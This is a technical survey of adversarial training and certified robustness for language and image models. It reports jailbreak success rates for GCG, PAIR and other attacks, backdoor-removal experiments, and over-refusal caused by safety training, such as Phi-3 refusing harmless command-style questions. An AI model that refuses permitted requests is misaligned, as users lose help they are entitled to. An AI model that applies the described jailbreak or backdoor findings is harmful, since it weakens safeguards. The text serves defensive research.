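Xhonneux and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced that search with ten steps of PGD on the prompt's embeddings, which take 20 passes. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), is meant to make refusals harder to break, whereas FreeLB attacked embeddings to improve accuracy on ordinary text. CAT limits the perturbation of each token's embedding to a radius of $\varepsilon$.

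Each safety example consists of a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful reply $h$ and a safe reply $s$, which is always a one-line refusal. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta^*$ that makes $h$ most likely. With $E(x)$ for the prompt's embeddings, and an ordinary question $a$ with its answer $b$, training minimizes the average of

$$\underbrace{-\tfrac12\log p(s \mid E(x)+\delta^*) + \tfrac12\log p(h \mid E(x)+\delta^*)}_{\text{safety loss}} \;\underbrace{-\log p(b \mid a)}_{\text{utility loss}}.$$

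The safety loss makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply $h$ less likely under attack. The utility loss keeps the model answering ordinary questions, which make up seven of every eight training examples. In early runs, the term that lowers the probability of $h$ tended to dominate, and models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues capped how much that term could reduce the loss.

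They set $\varepsilon$ relative to the average size of each model's token embeddings, and list 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For Gemma and Phi-3, the main text gives 0.1, but the appendix lists 0.3 for CAT. The radius therefore differs between models but is the same for every input to one model. If 0.05 means 5% of the average norm, the ball is tiny compared with the distance between two embeddings of average norm at right angles to each other, which is about 28 times the radius.

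The next table gives results before and after CAT. The attack columns show the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each jailbreak succeeded. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 38.9 → 38.3 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 69.4 → 67.3 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
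| Mistral-7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 54.3 → 50.7 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 43.2 → 43.0 | 6.3 → 6.0 |

A good deal of the robustness carries over to real attacks, even though the training attacks didn't change any real tokens. The perturbations seem to be responsible. GCG's success rate on Gemma fell by 62.5 points when Xhonneux and colleagues trained the model with a single attack step per example, but by only 2.5 points when they used a related loss and no attack. After adversarial training, however, PAIR still succeeded on most requests to Mistral-7B and as often as before on Phi-3.

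They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks could stand in for GCG because they take less compute. The evidence for this is thin. All the models compared are versions of Gemma, and the p-value of 0.0075 suggests there were only four of them, since a correlation of 0.9925 across four models would give that value.

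CAT does not protect an open-weight model from an attacker who can change its embeddings. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, the embedding attack broke every trained model they tested.

CAT also reduces helpfulness more than the MMLU column shows. MMLU is usually run without the chat format that users see, and a model can refuse far more often in that format. Asked 40 harmless questions in the chat format, Phi-3 answered 97.5% before CAT and 65% after. R2D2, the comparison model, answered only 42.5%. The questions were phrased as commands, like most of the harmful requests in training, so Phi-3 had partly learned to refuse that style of sentence.

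### A theory for linear transformers

Fu and Wang asked why training on perturbed embeddings should help against changed text. They studied a model simple enough to solve, a single attention layer without the usual softmax, preceded by an embedding matrix $W$. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, followed by a new $x$ whose $y$ the model must predict. The weights $w$ differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

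During training, the attacker moves each embedded example $Wx_i$ by at most $\varepsilon$. At test time, a different attacker changes the raw inputs of the last $M$ examples by at most $\rho$ each, which stands in for a jailbreak at the end of a prompt. Let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ be the singular values of $W$ after training. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under the second attack is at most

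$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1).$$

The first term falls as the training radius grows. With singular values 2 and 1, the ratio $\sum_i\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4)$ is 17 without adversarial training, 8.5 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1 at $\varepsilon = 2$. Large singular values raise the numerator and small ones lower the denominator, so the bound favours a matrix that stretches all directions about equally. It also depends on scale in a familiar way. If $W$ becomes ten times larger and $\varepsilon$ stays at 2, the ratio climbs back to almost 17. (The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so changing $\varepsilon$ may change them too, and the example holds them fixed only for simplicity.)

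This is the first theoretical account of CAT, and it links a perturbation in one space to robustness in another, but it leaves a lot open. An upper bound can fall while the true error rises, and the $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term does not shrink however large $\varepsilon$ gets. The theorem also describes a model that minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss rather than the loss itself, and it requires embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. Finally, the theorem assumes a test-time attacker who can change inputs continuously, whereas a person writing a prompt must choose among tokens.

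More troubling, the bound's constant term permits a model that always predicts zero. Such a model has constant error and is perfectly robust, like a chatbot that refuses every request. With $W$ fixed, the trained model's prediction shrinks towards zero for every prompt as $\varepsilon$ grows, because its formula contains the inverse of a matrix to which training adds a multiple of $\varepsilon^2$.

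### Six models at one radius

Fu and Wang also trained six chat models with CAT at a radius of 0.05. They attacked each with 100 harmful requests, five times per request. To measure utility, they had another language model compare the chat models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. The table gives percentages before and after CAT.

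| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Utility win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

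After training, the attack success rate fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of six attacks and six models. The exception was the GCQ attack on Llama-2, where it rose from 5.6% to 8.0%. But the average win rate also fell, from 83% to 47%. Mistral-7B resisted nearly every attack after training, but lost to the older model about five times out of six. At least some of its robustness may come from answering badly in general, which can't be separated from real resistance using attack success rates alone.

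Mistral-7B appeared much less damaged in the experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, where it lost 3.6 points on MMLU at the same nominal radius. The two groups used different thresholds and trained different parts of the network. Still, open-ended answers reveal damage that multiple-choice questions can miss.

Fu and Wang then used their theory to design ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values. Vicuna's win rate recovered to 65.1%, with GCG succeeding 16.4% of the time. Mistral's win rate rose to 29.1%, but Llama-3.1's fell further, to 29.7%. I doubt the penalty explains all of the recovery, because ER-CAT also gives the safety loss a weight of 0.1, against 0.5 for ordinary CAT, and a lower safety weight should help utility by itself. Changing the strength of the penalty fivefold made no consistent difference.

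None of these runs varies $\varepsilon$, so they don't test the theory's main prediction. Xhonneux and colleagues did vary it on Gemma, but they report in their main text that a larger $\varepsilon$ increased robustness and reduced utility, and describe the opposite trend in their appendix.

### Latent adversarial training

Embeddings are only the first features a language model computes. Latent adversarial training perturbs the features at a deeper layer and trains the model to behave correctly despite the change. Researchers had tried this on image models for years before *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) applied it to language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

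They say explicitly that they are not defending against attackers who can access the hidden layers. They want protection against failures that developers have not found, and they expect some of these to be easier to trigger by perturbing a network's abstract features than through its inputs. Some of the perturbed states cannot be produced by any input, which they consider part of the method's appeal.

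Casper and colleagues had no principled way to set the radius, so they trained with several values and compared the trade-offs between clean and robust performance. Because neurons differ in their range of activations, they also tried a normalized distance, which made no clear difference. Whatever the norm, they clipped each perturbed activation to the range seen in the current batch, to keep the attack from using values the network never produces. They chose the layer by trying many, so latent training had an extra setting to tune. They also acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret.

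The ImageNet experiments used 18 types of attack that no model had trained on. Latent training improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy by 68% more than pixel-space adversarial training did, measured by the area under the best trade-off curve. Most checkpoints from pixel-space training were less robust to these attacks than the original network. In the text experiments, however, the comparison method already perturbed embeddings, and moving the attack to the third of 24 layers brought only 1.1% more improvement against human-written adversarial examples. Most of the benefit may come from moving the perturbation away from the raw input, and the exact layer may matter less.

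A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. With Llama-2, latent training removed backdoors better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another. Some runs of both methods entrenched the backdoors instead.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used perturbations that push the model towards a specific harmful reply, as in CAT, rather than just raising the loss in any way possible. The perturbations act on layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, only at the prompt positions, and each layer has its own $l_2$ limit. They found these limits by a search too.

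The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent. The last row is for refusal training combined with attacks on the embeddings and on the four layers.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| With feature attacks | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 |

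Here the gain in robustness to real prompts came with a 2.6-point drop on MMLU and almost no drop in willingness to answer harmless requests, which stayed at 99.8%. The true attack success rates may be even lower, since the automatic grader seems to have counted more false successes than real ones in some cases. However, Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model by hand. The Llama-3 results also don't include a model trained with embedding attacks alone, so we cannot tell what attacking the deeper layers added.

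Their backdoor experiment is a cleaner test of transfer, because the trigger is a real input that training never contained. They started from five models with known backdoors and scored the answers for harmlessness. One model scored −10.1 with the trigger present. Ordinary preference training raised this to −4.3, and the same training with latent attacks raised it to 2.5. Training with latent attacks gave better results than ordinary preference training on all five models.

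### Defending one point and attacking another

Slim and colleagues studied the choice of layer in *Where to Defend?*, using the text-transmission system mentioned earlier, in which a receiver reconstructs each sentence. The attacker can change each number in the output of the embeddings, the encoder or the compression step by up to 0.3. They measured the result with BLEU, which here scores the overlap between the words sent and the words received from 0 to 1.

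On speeches from the European Parliament, the undefended system scored a BLEU of about 0.71 when attacked at the embeddings, 0.10 when attacked after the encoder, and 0.96 when attacked after the compression. The next table shows how adversarial training at one of these points changed the scores.

| Trained at | Attack at embeddings | Attack after encoder | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | +0.149 | +0.615 | −0.086 |
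| Encoder output | −0.444 | +0.537 | −0.26 |

Training at the embeddings protected the encoder's output better than training at the encoder's output did. Training at the encoder's output made the embeddings more vulnerable, and the loss was even larger, at 0.587, on speeches from the British Parliament. Training at both points kept most of the gain and avoided most of the damage. All these effects were much smaller under a harsher model of the radio channel.

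The asymmetry makes sense because a perturbation of the embeddings passes through the encoder, so training on it exposes every later layer to disturbed features. When the perturbation is added after the encoder, the encoder never receives a disturbed input during training, and nothing stops it from becoming steeper. The chain rule revealed the same gap in the Trap penalty. Slim and colleagues leave testing such explanations to future work.

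They also tried to predict the weakest point before running any attack. For each point they computed

$$s = \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert_1,$$

with the gradient taken at clean features. This is the first-order rise in loss under a per-entry bound. The ranking matched the damage that the attacks did, with the encoder's output most vulnerable and the compressed features least. It is a useful check because it takes only one backward pass, but three items fall into the right order by chance one time in six. The ranking also depends on using 0.3 everywhere, so rescaling the features at one point could change it.

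Slim and colleagues replaced the receiver with a classifier that labelled reviews as positive or negative. Three of the four defences, which trained at the embeddings, after the encoder or at both, collapsed into giving every review the same label, for an accuracy of about 49% or 50%. Only training after the compression produced a working classifier, with 84% to 89% accuracy on clean text. When the attacker perturbed the embeddings, that classifier was less accurate than the undefended one, by 5 to 11 percentage points on one dataset and about 31 on the other. Slim and colleagues suspect that a radius of 0.1 or less would have avoided the collapse.

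Every attack in this study perturbs features, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone edits the text. But a changed word affects the embeddings first, so the most worrying result is that encoder training fails against embedding attacks.

### Layers and radii in recent work

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models against perturbations of real tokens, embeddings or deeper layers, then attacked the models with real tokens. The models classify text rather than generate it. The table gives the percentage of GCG attacks that made them mislabel film reviews. For latent training, it also gives the layer and radius that worked best.

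| Model | Best layer, radius | Undefended | R2D2 | Embeddings | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4, 1.0 | 97 | 58 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 8, 1.5 | 99 | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4, 0.5 | 97 | 19 | 19 | 14 |

Latent training did best on all three models and lowered clean accuracy by at most five points. It also updated every weight, while the embedding version updated less than 1% of them, so depth may not be the only reason for the difference. Each attack ran for only ten rounds.

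The advantage nearly disappeared on another task, PasswordMatch, where prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long and the attack adds ten more. GCG succeeded against an undefended Pythia 92% of the time, against the latent-trained model 88% of the time, and against the R2D2 model 4% of the time. He and colleagues conclude that latent training transfers poorly when the added text is about as long as the prompt. A norm ball in feature space seems to approximate a few extra tokens in a long review well enough, but not an attack that makes up a third or more of the input.

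They also inserted a small repair module into Pythia at a single layer. It did little near the end of the network, which they attribute to the perturbation having already spread through the earlier layers. Correcting the last 20 tokens instead of only the last one lowered GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that, on Qwen3-8B, attacking a single layer between 8 and 16 during training improved safety the most, while attacking the embeddings or the final layers improved it much less. Larger radii kept helping, but only slightly beyond $\varepsilon = 1$. Cohen and colleagues found nearly the reverse ordering of layers on BERT-base, where perturbing the embeddings worked far better than perturbing any later layer. The best layer appears to depend on the goal of the training. Cohen and colleagues wanted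 accuracy with little training data, which may favour perturbations that resemble typos, while refusing a harmful request may depend on concepts that form deeper in the network.

Researchers still choose radii by trial and habit. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes training three models not to leak information, using the same $l_2$ radius of 2.0 at four depths in each. The attack may never reach that radius, because it takes only eight steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If each step changes every number by 0.001, a token's vector of 4,096 numbers can move at most 0.51 from its starting point, about a quarter of the radius. Comparing radii between papers therefore also requires knowing the step size and the number of steps.

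Training may not always require searching for the worst perturbation. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) proposes adding normalized random noise to vulnerable layers for 20 training steps, then averaging the new and original weights to limit the loss of general ability. As a control, Casper and colleagues had used random noise of the same norm, but on images it never matched the best latent attacks.

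## What can be guaranteed under each kind of bound

What a certificate proves about an input $x$ depends on which rule limits the attacker:

- Under a pixel-space bound, every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets the same label as $x$. This is useful to anyone whose attackers submit images.
- For direct feature perturbations, the head gives the same label to $\varphi(x)+\eta$ for every $\eta$ of norm at most $\varepsilon$. This is useful if someone can interfere with the features, and it can also be one step in a proof about inputs.
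- Under a feature-distance bound, every image whose features lie within $\varepsilon$ of $\varphi(x)$ gets the same label. This is useful to anyone who trusts $\varphi$ to measure the changes that matter.

Mangal and colleagues distinguish between certifying a model before and after deployment. Before deployment, a developer can measure the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and a certifier approves. Apart from sampling error, this share is a lower bound on accuracy under any permitted attack, provided that inputs with different true labels are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. After deployment, the system can check each incoming input and refuse to answer if the check fails, though an attacker can still cause refusals. If the check passes, no attack within $\varepsilon$ has changed the predicted label, because the original input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the one received.

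### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\xi) = c\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that $g$ gives the same label everywhere within the $l_2$ radius

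$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $p_B = 1 - p_A$, this simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.999$, the radius is $0.5 \times 3.09 \approx 1.55$. With $p_A = 0.9$ it is only 0.64.

The proof makes no assumptions about how $f$ works. Moving the input by $\delta$ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by $\delta$. This shift lowers the winning class's probability the most when $f$ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and in that case the probability is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$. This stays above one half as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

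Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the input and accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if every copy gets the same label, it can only establish that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

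A larger $\sigma$ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) reports clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 85.1%, 79.2% and 67.4% for $\sigma$ of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5.

The guarantee is also much weaker in $l_\infty$ for large images. An $l_2$ radius of 1.55 covers every $l_\infty$ change of up to 7/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, but only up to 1/255 on a 224×224 image. Other noise distributions may not help much, since *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves upper limits on the radii that broad classes of these distributions can certify.

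### Margins and Lipschitz constants

A cheaper certificate compares the model's scores. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and suppose that no such gap can change by more than $K$ per unit of distance. The label then cannot change within a radius of

$$R = \frac{\Delta}{K}.$$

With a gap of 2 and $K = 4$, the radius is 0.5. Once the developer has a bound on $K$, each certificate takes only one pass through the model, so Mangal and colleagues consider this method well suited to checks after deployment. The usual bounds on $K$ are too loose for networks trained without regard to them, so developers train the network and the certificate together, choosing layers whose stretch is easy to bound. The method doesn't work for ordinary transformers because their attention layers have no Lipschitz bound.

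Mangal and colleagues also cite a proof that this restriction need not reduce accuracy in principle. If the classes are far enough apart, some function classifies everything correctly and has $\Delta/K$ equal to the exact distance to the decision boundary, though training may not find it.

The same formula certifies direct feature perturbations if the head is linear. The gap between classes $y$ and $k$ changes by at most $\lVert w_y - w_k\rVert_2$ per unit of feature distance, where $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the head's weights for the two classes. The smallest ratio of gap to norm over all classes $k \neq y$ is the exact radius at which a feature-space attack first succeeds.

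### Certifying features instead of labels

Smoothing can also limit how far an attack on the input moves the features. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average an encoder's features over noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat\varphi(x) = \mathbb E_\xi\big[\varphi(x+\xi)\big], \qquad \lVert\varphi\rVert_2 = 1.$$

They then measure how well the original encoder copes with noise, on a scale from 0 to 1:

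$$s(x) = \tfrac12\Big(1 + \mathbb E_\xi\big[\cos(\varphi(x+\xi), \varphi(x))\big]\Big).$$

Their theorem states that, for every $x'$ within $l_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$,

$$\cos\big(\hat\varphi(x'), \varphi(x)\big) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s(x)) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

provided that $\Phi^{-1}(s(x)) > \varepsilon/\sigma$. The proof is close to that of randomized smoothing, with a similarity score in place of the probability of a class. Averaging can shorten the feature vector, but dividing by a length below 1 only raises a positive similarity. The condition in the theorem keeps the bound positive.

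Setting the right-hand side to 0.5 gives the radius within which the similarity stays at or above that value:

$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(s(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(0.75)\big).$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the average similarity under noise is 0.9, so $s = 0.95$. The radius is then $0.5 \times (1.645 - 0.674) \approx 0.49$. At half that distance, the theorem guarantees a similarity of about 0.75.

A cosine similarity of at least 0.5 is a weak guarantee because it allows the feature vector to turn by up to 60 degrees. At that angle, a unit vector has moved a distance of 1, which is its own length. Limiting the movement to a tenth of that length would require a similarity of at least 0.995.

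Most encoders are too unstable under noise to give a useful radius. Xia and colleagues therefore put a small denoising network before the encoder and a correction network after it, and leave the encoder unchanged. They trained the two networks on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes and tested on 2,500 other images from the same classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives results at $\sigma = 0.5$, without and with the two networks.

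| Encoder | Average radius for similarity 0.5 | Certified at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Certified at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 → 0.455 | 2.6% → 94.3% | 0% → 37.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.134 → 0.514 | 5.6% → 98.1% | 0% → 56.4% |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.009 → 0.363 | 0.1% → 74.0% | 0% → 22.0% |

These radii are small. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, an $l_2$ change of 0.455 moves each colour value by less than a third of an 8-bit step. Attacks needed much larger changes to succeed. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the stronger of two white-box attacks still left 58.2% of CLIP's features above the threshold, though this fell to 5.4% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The true radii are probably between the certified ones and those at which the attacks succeeded.

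Xia and colleagues also protected the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Under an $l_\infty$ attack of 16/255, this raised LLaVA's accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from 8.2% to 84.8%. No certificate covers this result. Such an attack can have an $l_2$ norm of about 24 on a 224×224 image, roughly 90 times the average radius they certified for CLIP at the noise level used.

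### From similar features to the same label

To certify a label, we also need to know how close the features are to a decision boundary. Suppose each class has a unit vector $t_k$, such as the embedding of a caption, and the model picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's features. Let $a_y$ be the similarity to the winning class, $a_k$ the similarity to a competitor, and $\rho$ the similarity between the two class vectors. The winner stays ahead of that competitor as long as the attacked features keep a similarity to the clean ones above

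$$\gamma = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(a_y - a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

The fraction is the squared distance from the clean features to the boundary between the two classes. The label cannot change if the similarity stays above the largest $\gamma$ among all competing classes. The earlier formula gives the certified radius when $(1+\gamma)/2$ replaces 0.75.

With $a_y = 0.9$, $a_k = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0$, the threshold is 0.82, and the encoder in the example above has a certified radius of about 0.15. For two similar captions with $a_y = 0.30$, $a_k = 0.25$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.997, and the same encoder has no certified radius.

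The experiments show the same contrast. With CLIP, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, Xia and colleagues certified the correct class for 72.6% of the ImageNet images, but the correct caption for only 3.6% of images from COCO, a set of captioned photographs. Ordinary randomized smoothing certified 73.3% on the ImageNet task. Feature-Space Smoothing therefore offers no clear gain for a single classifier, but it lets several tasks share one certified encoder.

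### Verifying a ball around word embeddings

For direct perturbations of a transformer's embeddings, a verifier encloses all the permitted embeddings in a geometric set and computes how each layer transforms that set. Where it cannot represent a layer's output exactly, it uses a slightly larger set that contains the exact output. If every point in the final set has the property of interest, so does the network's output for every permitted perturbation.

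The simplest sets give each number a lower and an upper limit, but they do not record how the numbers depend on one another. If $u$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, interval arithmetic puts $u - u$ between $-2$ and $2$, although it is always zero. This is a serious problem for attention, which multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the same perturbation. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues represent such quantities as polynomials in shared variables, so that terms can cancel.

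They also use the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, the ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, so the second is at most 0.3 and the first token must receive the most attention.

Many of Zhang and colleagues' certificates concern attention instead of the model's answer. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested these heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.0005, they could certify that one head kept its main target in every sentence, but they could certify this for the other head in only 1.7% of cases. At a radius of 0.002, certification failed for both.

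The first-layer results are proofs. For deeper layers, the verifier approximates the preceding layers by a linear function and needs a limit on the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this limit by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but sampling cannot prove that the limit holds. They also have a provable limit, but on a small test network it was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. Verification is also slow, taking about 45 minutes per input for a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters.

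These balls contain no word swaps, because the nearest other token is many radii away. A per-entry ball of this size could instead describe rounding errors in stored embeddings. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for changes that a text system can produce. The bound covers different ways of splitting the same text into tokens, such as "revolution" as one token or as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", but not changes of wording. For a one-layer transformer, the limit on the average worst-case change in output grows with $\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the permitted edit distance between the token sequences.

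### Certificates in perceptual distance

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, give what they believe to be the first certificates for LPIPS. Their classifier stores learned points, called prototypes, in AlexNet's LPIPS feature space and gives each image the label of the nearest one. If the nearest prototype of the right class is at distance 0.5 and the nearest of any other class is at 0.9, the label cannot change for any perturbation of LPIPS distance less than 0.2. A move of length $r$ changes the distance to each prototype by at most $r$, so it shrinks the gap of 0.4 by at most $2r$.

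The distance to the plane halfway between two prototypes gives a better radius. If the two prototypes in the example are 1 apart, the image's features lie $(0.9^2 - 0.5^2)/2 = 0.28$ from that plane.

Voráček and Hein's classifier has a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5% on CIFAR-10. They compare it with the AlexNet version of perceptual adversarial training, which scored 9.8% under the LPA attack at an LPIPS radius of 0.5. Their classifier scored 70.3% under LPA.

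The same classifier's accuracy falls to 2% under $l_\infty$ changes of 4/255 and to 0% at 8/255. This is consistent with the certificate, because AlexNet is itself easy to fool and a faint pixel pattern can move an image's features out of the certified ball. The proof holds for LPIPS, but it doesn't cover every change that people would fail to notice.

Adversarially training the measuring network doesn't solve this, because the resulting metric has no guarantee, as Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge of R-LPIPS. Their later metric, LipSim, has one. Given a reference picture and two distorted copies, it certifies that the metric will keep ranking the same copy closer if someone alters the reference within a certain $l_2$ radius. That radius is the gap between the two scores divided by the distance between the copies' embeddings. The certificate covers the metric's ranking even if people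 would disagree with it. A larger margin during training raised the certified scores but lowered agreement with people on unaltered pictures.

### When the attacker uses a larger set

A certificate for one set of perturbations doesn't cover an attacker who goes outside it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, bound how much worse such an attacker can do. Let $S(x)$ be the set used in training and $T(x)$ a larger set that contains it. They define the variation of the features over $T$ as

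$$V(\varphi, T) = \mathbb E_x \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert\varphi(x_1) - \varphi(x_2)\rVert_2.$$

If the head has Lipschitz constant at most $L_g$ and the loss has Lipschitz constant $\rho$, then

$$\text{loss under } T \;-\; \text{loss under } S \;\le\; \rho\,L_g\,V(\varphi, T),$$

where both losses are averages over the data under the worst attack in each set. With $\rho = 1$, $L_g = 2$ and a variation of 0.3, the larger set can add at most 0.6 to the average loss. This is a guarantee about the average, so it cannot certify the label of any particular input.

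The trainer doesn't know $T$, so they cannot measure the variation over it. Dai and colleagues prove that, for linear encoders and $l_p$ balls, the variation over $T$ is at most a constant times the variation over $S$. The proof requires a limit on the ratio of the encoder's largest stretch to its smallest. They found a similar pattern in 315 saved versions of image classifiers for each training set, but have no proof for neural networks. They warn that their bounds can be quite loose.

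The theory suggests penalizing variation over $S$ during training. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the accuracy of an $l_\infty$-trained model against a combination of attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%. Adding the penalty to perceptual adversarial training raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8% with no loss of clean accuracy. This is below the 40.5% that Voráček and Hein certified, but the model trained with the penalty also had 29.4% accuracy under $l_\infty$ attacks of 8/255, compared with zero for theirs.

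### Equal radii on different models

Since each model defines its own feature ball, a certificate at radius 1 may be strong for one model and trivial for another. Rescaling a model's features changes the radius without changing any predictions. One remedy is to measure perturbations for every model with the same external network, as Voráček and Hein do with AlexNet. Another is to divide the feature radius by the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which gives a radius in pixels.

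Xia and colleagues state the attacker's limit in pixels from the start, but their measure of success still depends on the encoder. In the earlier example of an offset, the two classes had features $(1, 10)$ and $(-1, 10)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so guaranteeing a similarity of at least 0.5 would not rule out a change of class. The label certificate avoids this problem because its threshold depends on where the boundary between classes lies. In their results, the choice of certificate changed which encoder had the larger average radius. EVA-CLIP's was smaller than CLIP's for features but larger for ImageNet labels, at 0.91 compared with 0.82.

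### Radii that depend on the input

A relative bound complicates checks after deployment, because the system sees only the attacked features $X'$ and not the original $X$. If the attack shortened the features, a ball of radius $\lambda\lVert X'\rVert_F$ around $X'$ may not contain $X$. The check is valid again with a radius of

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\lVert X'\rVert_F.$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ this is only 11% larger. For $\lambda = 0.5$ it is twice as large, and the ball reaches zero.

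Several papers on randomized smoothing chose a separate noise level $\sigma$ for each test input, so that inputs near a decision boundary could get less noise than those far from it. Súkeník and colleagues showed that the certificates in some of these papers are invalid. The standard formula assumes that the original and attacked inputs get the same $\sigma$, but the method may choose a different $\sigma$ for the attacked input.

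Even a small difference in $\sigma$ matters in high dimensions, because the length of the noise is almost constant for a given $\sigma$. On CIFAR-10, the length is about 27.7, give or take 0.35, when $\sigma = 0.5$, and typically 26.1 when $\sigma = 0.47$. A classifier could tell the two apart by length alone and give the same underlying image different labels.

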